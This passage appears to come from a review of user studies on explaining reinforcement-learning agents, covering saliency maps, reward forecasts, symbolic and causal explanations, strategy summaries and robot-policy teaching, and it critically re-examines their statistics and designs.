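| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.94 |
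| Next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.98 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well with the sentence about the next action as with the video, but the sentence hardly helped them. The reward forecast had the lowest ratings and the second-highest accuracy. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on the next action, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, although that result comes from just 48 answers. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies also found poor performance alongside high confidence.

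The saliency maps systematically misled people. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. For example, participants most often thought the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. They may have mistaken bright objects for the agent's goals.

The video's success is weak support for explanation methods, because someone who watches Ms. Pac-Man chase ghosts can infer the goal without learning anything about how the agent chooses its actions. The result supports the view that replaying an agent's behaviour is a strong alternative to more elaborate explanations. But even with the video, people mistook the dot-eating agent for the one whose goal was pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

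The reward forecast is related to the belief map and comes from Towers and colleagues' earlier work on splitting a Q-value by time step. Participants' accuracy with the forecast partly reflects an easy clue, since only the agent trying to die expected negative rewards. They identified that agent 50.5 per cent of the time. Their accuracy averaged about 30 per cent for the other three goals, where they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of a certain size and frequency. Some participants found the explanations or the task itself confusing, so engineers who already understand rewards might do better.

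Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on agents but not with people. A belief map shows the places and actions an agent expects, so it might have helped people distinguish the dot-eater from the ghost-hunter. It would also take more effort to interpret than the forecast did.

### Preferring and using symbolic explanations

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two studies of their symbolic explanations with 100 students in total. The first tested which explanations people prefer. Each participant saw the agent's plan, a foil and two explanations in random order, and chose the more useful explanation. For foils that failed in Montezuma's Revenge, 20 people chose between the missing precondition and a plain statement that the action couldn't be carried out in the state shown. For foils that cost too much in Sokoban, another 20 chose between rules linking concepts to costs and a list of what each action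 in the foil cost.

Nineteen of the 20 people in the precondition group chose the symbolic explanation. For costs, the main text reports 16 of 20, but the appendix says 14. The published significance levels are 0.00000001 for preconditions and 0.03 for costs, but an exact two-sided binomial test against an even split gives about 0.00004 for 19 of 20, 0.01 for 16 of 20 and 0.12 for 14 of 20. The preference for symbolic explanations is therefore clear for preconditions, but for costs it is significant only if the main text has the right count.

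Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the alternatives were shorter, which should have helped them because people tend to like concise explanations. However, the alternative to the precondition only told people that the action had failed, when they wanted to know why. The list of costs was a stronger alternative because it contained information, and more people chose it than chose the failure message. Participants rated the explanations they chose as only partly complete, at 3.47 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.21 for costs. The few who commented generally wanted to know more about the game's rules, such as which actions would have worked.

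The second study tested whether the explanations help people do the task themselves. Participants learned five concepts, took a quiz on them, and then played the version of Sokoban in which pushing the box with the switch off ends the game. The researchers asked everyone to finish within three minutes and promised bonuses to the fastest. Whenever participants tried an action without its precondition, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read which precondition was missing. The other group saw a saliency map, computed from a trained agent's value estimate with the blur method, and was told that an AI agent would focus on the highlighted parts.

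The study collected 60 responses and excluded 12 from people who hadn't reported looking at the explanation. The table shows the averages for the remaining 48, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Concepts (23 people) | Saliency maps (25 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 0.021 |
| Steps | 35.9 ± 9.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 | 0.038 |

Both differences are significant at the 5 per cent level, but the threefold difference in time may be misleading. The wide interval for the saliency group implies a standard deviation of about 150 seconds. If everyone had finished within three minutes, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 80 seconds, so some people must have taken much longer. A few very slow players could account for much of the gap. The saliency group took only about one and a half times as many steps. They also took about twice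 as long per step, perhaps because they were trying to make sense of the maps.

The comparison with saliency maps was unfair for this task. To finish the game, players had to discover that the switch must be on before they push the box, and the symbolic explanation stated this rule. A saliency map shows which parts of the screen affect the agent's value estimate. All the maps highlighted the switch, along with other things, but a player can't tell from the highlighting whether to turn the switch on or off.

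Sreedharan and colleagues chose saliency maps because they knew of no other method that could explain these failures without extra knowledge about the task. A sentence such as "look at the switch" would have been a closer comparison, since it gives the location in words but leaves out the rule. Including a group that received no explanation would also have shown whether the saliency maps helped people a little, had no effect or hindered them.

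The study measured how well people understood Sokoban, not whether they could predict what a trained agent would do.

### Choosing which moments to show

Saliency maps also did little for people in a study that gave the maps a fairer comparison. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined them with strategy summaries, which are short videos of an agent at selected moments. One kind of summary showed moments picked at random from the agent's play, so common situations appeared most often. The other used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that picks varied moments when the agent's Q-values differ greatly between actions. A wrong move at these moments would greatly reduce the agent's expected reward, much as in the states that VIPER's weights favour.

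Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups of 33 or 34. Each group saw one kind of video summary, with or without overlaid saliency maps. Participants watched three Pac-Man agents: one with the game's normal reward, one that earned points only for power pills, and one with a large extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would like to play on their behalf.

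People chose objects significantly better after seeing summaries of important moments than after seeing summaries of random moments, with or without saliency maps. Among people who saw no saliency maps, those shown important moments were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in either task. There was a trend towards better descriptions in writing when the maps were added to important moments, and towards better choices of agent when they were added to random moments.

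Most participants didn't mention the saliency maps when they justified their answers. One wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant." Huber and colleagues suggest that a moving heatmap is hard to follow and that people aren't used to reading one. With about 33 people in each group, though, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more between two groups, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

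Anderson and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps, reward bars (which show the separate Q-values from reward decomposition), and a combination of the two. According to Huber and colleagues' summary, saliency maps gave no clear advantage when people had to predict the agent's next action. When people had to describe how the agent worked, reward bars and the combination both had significant positive effects, while the effect of saliency maps alone was only marginal (p = 0.086). Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain or lose from each action, which saliency maps do not.

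These studies broadly agree that saliency maps do little to help non-experts understand an agent. Results for image classifiers are somewhat better. In two studies that Huber and colleagues cite, saliency maps improved people's predictions of a classifier's answers, although people were still right only about 60 per cent of the time. Huber and colleagues suggest that agents are harder because people must work out how the highlighted object affects the agent's behaviour over many steps, whereas with a photograph they only need to recognise the object.

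The studies disagree on whether people's opinions of an explanation are a useful guide to how much it helps them. In Huber and colleagues' study, people were more satisfied with the summaries that helped them more, but in Towers and colleagues' study, ratings did not match accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that Huber and colleagues compared two sets of videos in the same format, so people could judge the content. Towers and colleagues compared a video, a chart, a sentence and a heatmap, and people may rate a familiar format highly whatever it contains.

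### Causal explanations of strategy games

Causal explanations describe how one thing leads to another. A player in a strategy game might build barracks because barracks produce soldiers, and soldiers can destroy the enemy's base. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2020) develops such explanations for agents that play games such as StarCraft II. Experts first draw a graph of which quantities affect which others, and each link belongs to an action. The researchers tested whether the explanations helped by asking people to predict what the agent would do.

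Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, remove the need for experts to draw the graph. Experts still choose the quantities, such as the number of workers or barracks on each side. A program then records many games by a trained agent and fits a model $f$ that predicts how one quantity will change from the values of the others. The estimated effect of a quantity is

$$f(1,x) - f(0,x),$$

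where 0 stands for its average value, 1 for one standard deviation above average, and $x$ for everything else. The program draws a link if the middle 95 per cent of its estimates are all above zero or all below it. One graph covers all the recorded games, and a smaller one covers a single situation.

The estimates come from recorded games, not experiments, so they are causal only if no unrecorded factor affects both ends of a link. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption and present the graphs as descriptions of the agent's behaviour, not its internal reasoning. In a simplified version of the strategy game MicroRTS, their method predicted the agent's actions with 86.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.3 per cent for a decision tree, but the decision tree did better in cartpole.

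Eight strategy-game players, each with more than seven years of experience, tested the graphs. They were recruited through an email list for graduate students. In one condition, they saw the graph for the current situation. In the other, they saw Shapley values and could look back at earlier moments in the game. In both conditions they predicted what would happen a few steps later, but the questions were different. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight without it.

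Four experts did better with the graph and none did worse. A result this one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight, and Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. The questions also favoured the graph. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Someone could answer it by finding "enemy heavy" on the graph and following its links, without thinking about the agent's strategy.

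The experts' average ratings of the graph for a single situation ranged from 4.00 to 4.75 out of 5, but Zhang and colleagues don't report ratings for the Shapley values, so the two can't be compared. One expert's reaction shows why such ratings need careful interpretation. The graph contained a loop in which heavy units reduced the number of ranged units and ranged units reduced the number of heavy ones. This confused the expert at first, but after the experimenter clarified it, the expert accepted it as a sensible trade-off between two uses of the same resources. When Zhang and colleagues required the middle 99 per cent of estimates to agree instead of 95 per cent, both links in this loop disappeared from their graph of all the games. The trade-off may be real, but the expert was convinced by it without knowing how weak the evidence was.

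### Teaching people what a robot will do

People can also learn a policy from examples. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested two techniques from classroom teaching. Participants watched robots carry out tasks on small grids. One robot was a taxi that delivered packages, gained points at recharge stations and lost points for driving through mud. The other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later moves. Mud appeared as yellow squares and recharge stations as green hexagons, so participants had to learn the rewards from the robot's behaviour, not from what they already knew about mud.

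Between demonstrations, participants predicted the robot's route on a new grid. The 14 people in the control group only gave the route. Thirteen others also explained their reasoning. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and then gave the correct route. Narayan based the wrong routes on common mistakes in an earlier study. Everyone who answered incorrectly saw the correct route afterwards.

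All participants took a test at the end, and 30 of the 39 took another 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted how many routes were optimal and also measured regret, which is the total reward of the best route minus that of the participant's route. Unlike the count, regret distinguishes a route that wastes one move from a much worse one that goes through all the mud.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses about test scores, ratings and mental effort. The groups did not differ significantly in optimal routes on the first test (p = 0.528) or the later one (p = 0.873). The thesis's abstract nonetheless reports that the techniques improve retention. Between the tests, the average number of optimal routes rose in both groups that used the techniques and fell in the control group, but these differences weren't significant either (p = 0.590). The groups were so small that a comparison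 of two of them would reliably detect only a difference of more than about 1.1 standard deviations, so the study is weak evidence about whether the techniques work.

The participants' written explanations are more informative. Fifteen of the 25 people who gave one reasoned mainly about the robot's rewards and penalties, such as whether avoiding the mud was worth a detour. They generally predicted routes better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or repeated the instructions, but those comparison groups had only one to four people each, so this is weak evidence. It fits the idea that people understand agents through goals and trade-offs, which would also help explain why Anderson and colleagues' reward bars worked better than saliency maps.

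### Conversation and practical use

A language model could choose an explanation method for people and interpret the resulting charts. *TalkToAgent* does this for a controller that keeps water in a set of connected tanks at the right levels. Its developers tested it on 90 questions they had prepared. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in the prompt, it chose the right method 97.5 per cent of the time. With the smallest model they tried and no examples, accuracy fell to 85.0 per cent.

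This shows that the system can usually identify the kind of explanation a question needs. The developers judged the quality of the written answers themselves, on a few selected cases. They did not test whether operators understood the controller better or noticed when an answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues' results suggest that such testing matters, because people who were given a plain sentence felt they understood, but their answers did not support this.

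Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present a software library for counterfactual explanations in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. They applied it to an agent that moves bicycles between five rental stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. They used each of four methods to explain 100 decisions and measured the explanations by computer.

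In their results, the methods were either slow or sometimes wrong, a practical problem that can go unnoticed in small games. Three of the methods search for situations the agent could reach, as Gajcin and Dusparic had recommended, and these took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation. The other method trains a network for many hours beforehand and then produces each explanation in less than a thousandth of a second, but 18 per cent of its explanations broke a basic rule, such as a station holding more bicycles than it has room for. An operator might have to choose between waiting for an explanation and sometimes seeing an impossible situation, and only a study with operators could show which does more harm.

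Explanations based on an agent's imagined future still need such tests. Wenninghoff's *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* describes a prototype that uses an agent's learned model of its environment to draw the states the agent predicts it will reach. The images are small and blurred, and the imagined world can change when the agent returns to a place. Wenninghoff planned a study in which experienced developers would judge, with and without these images, whether an agent was going to solve its task. That study would be closer to how belief maps are meant to be used than asking the public about Ms. Pac-Man.

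### What students and small games leave open

Most participants in these studies were students or people recruited online. In Sreedharan and colleagues' preference study, half of each group had studied or knew something about AI, and the average age was about 25. An engineer who has spent months training an agent knows what its inputs mean and which faults are common, so they might get more from a saliency map or a reward forecast than these participants did. They might also be quicker to see a familiar fault in an ambiguous picture, as researchers did with Atari agents. We can't tell from novices' results which effect is stronger.

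When a study uses a familiar game, participants draw on knowledge that has nothing to do with the explanation. When Towers and colleagues showed people only the agent's next action, 255 of the 400 answers were "survive" or "eat dots", although each of the four goals was correct equally often. People apparently assumed that the agent was playing sensibly. That assumption would often be right for a well-trained agent, but it fails when the reward is badly designed, which is when people most need an explanation.

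Small games also have few rules. In the Sokoban study, one sentence explaining the switch removed the main difficulty, and players could test that explanation within seconds. In a hospital or a power station, an action may depend on dozens of conditions, and a person who learns one of them may wrongly conclude that nothing else matters.

The Sokoban study also used only explanations that named the right precondition, although Sreedharan and colleagues' program can name a wrong one. Researchers could test how people respond to wrong explanations by giving some players a plausible but false precondition and counting how many attempts they waste before they stop believing it.
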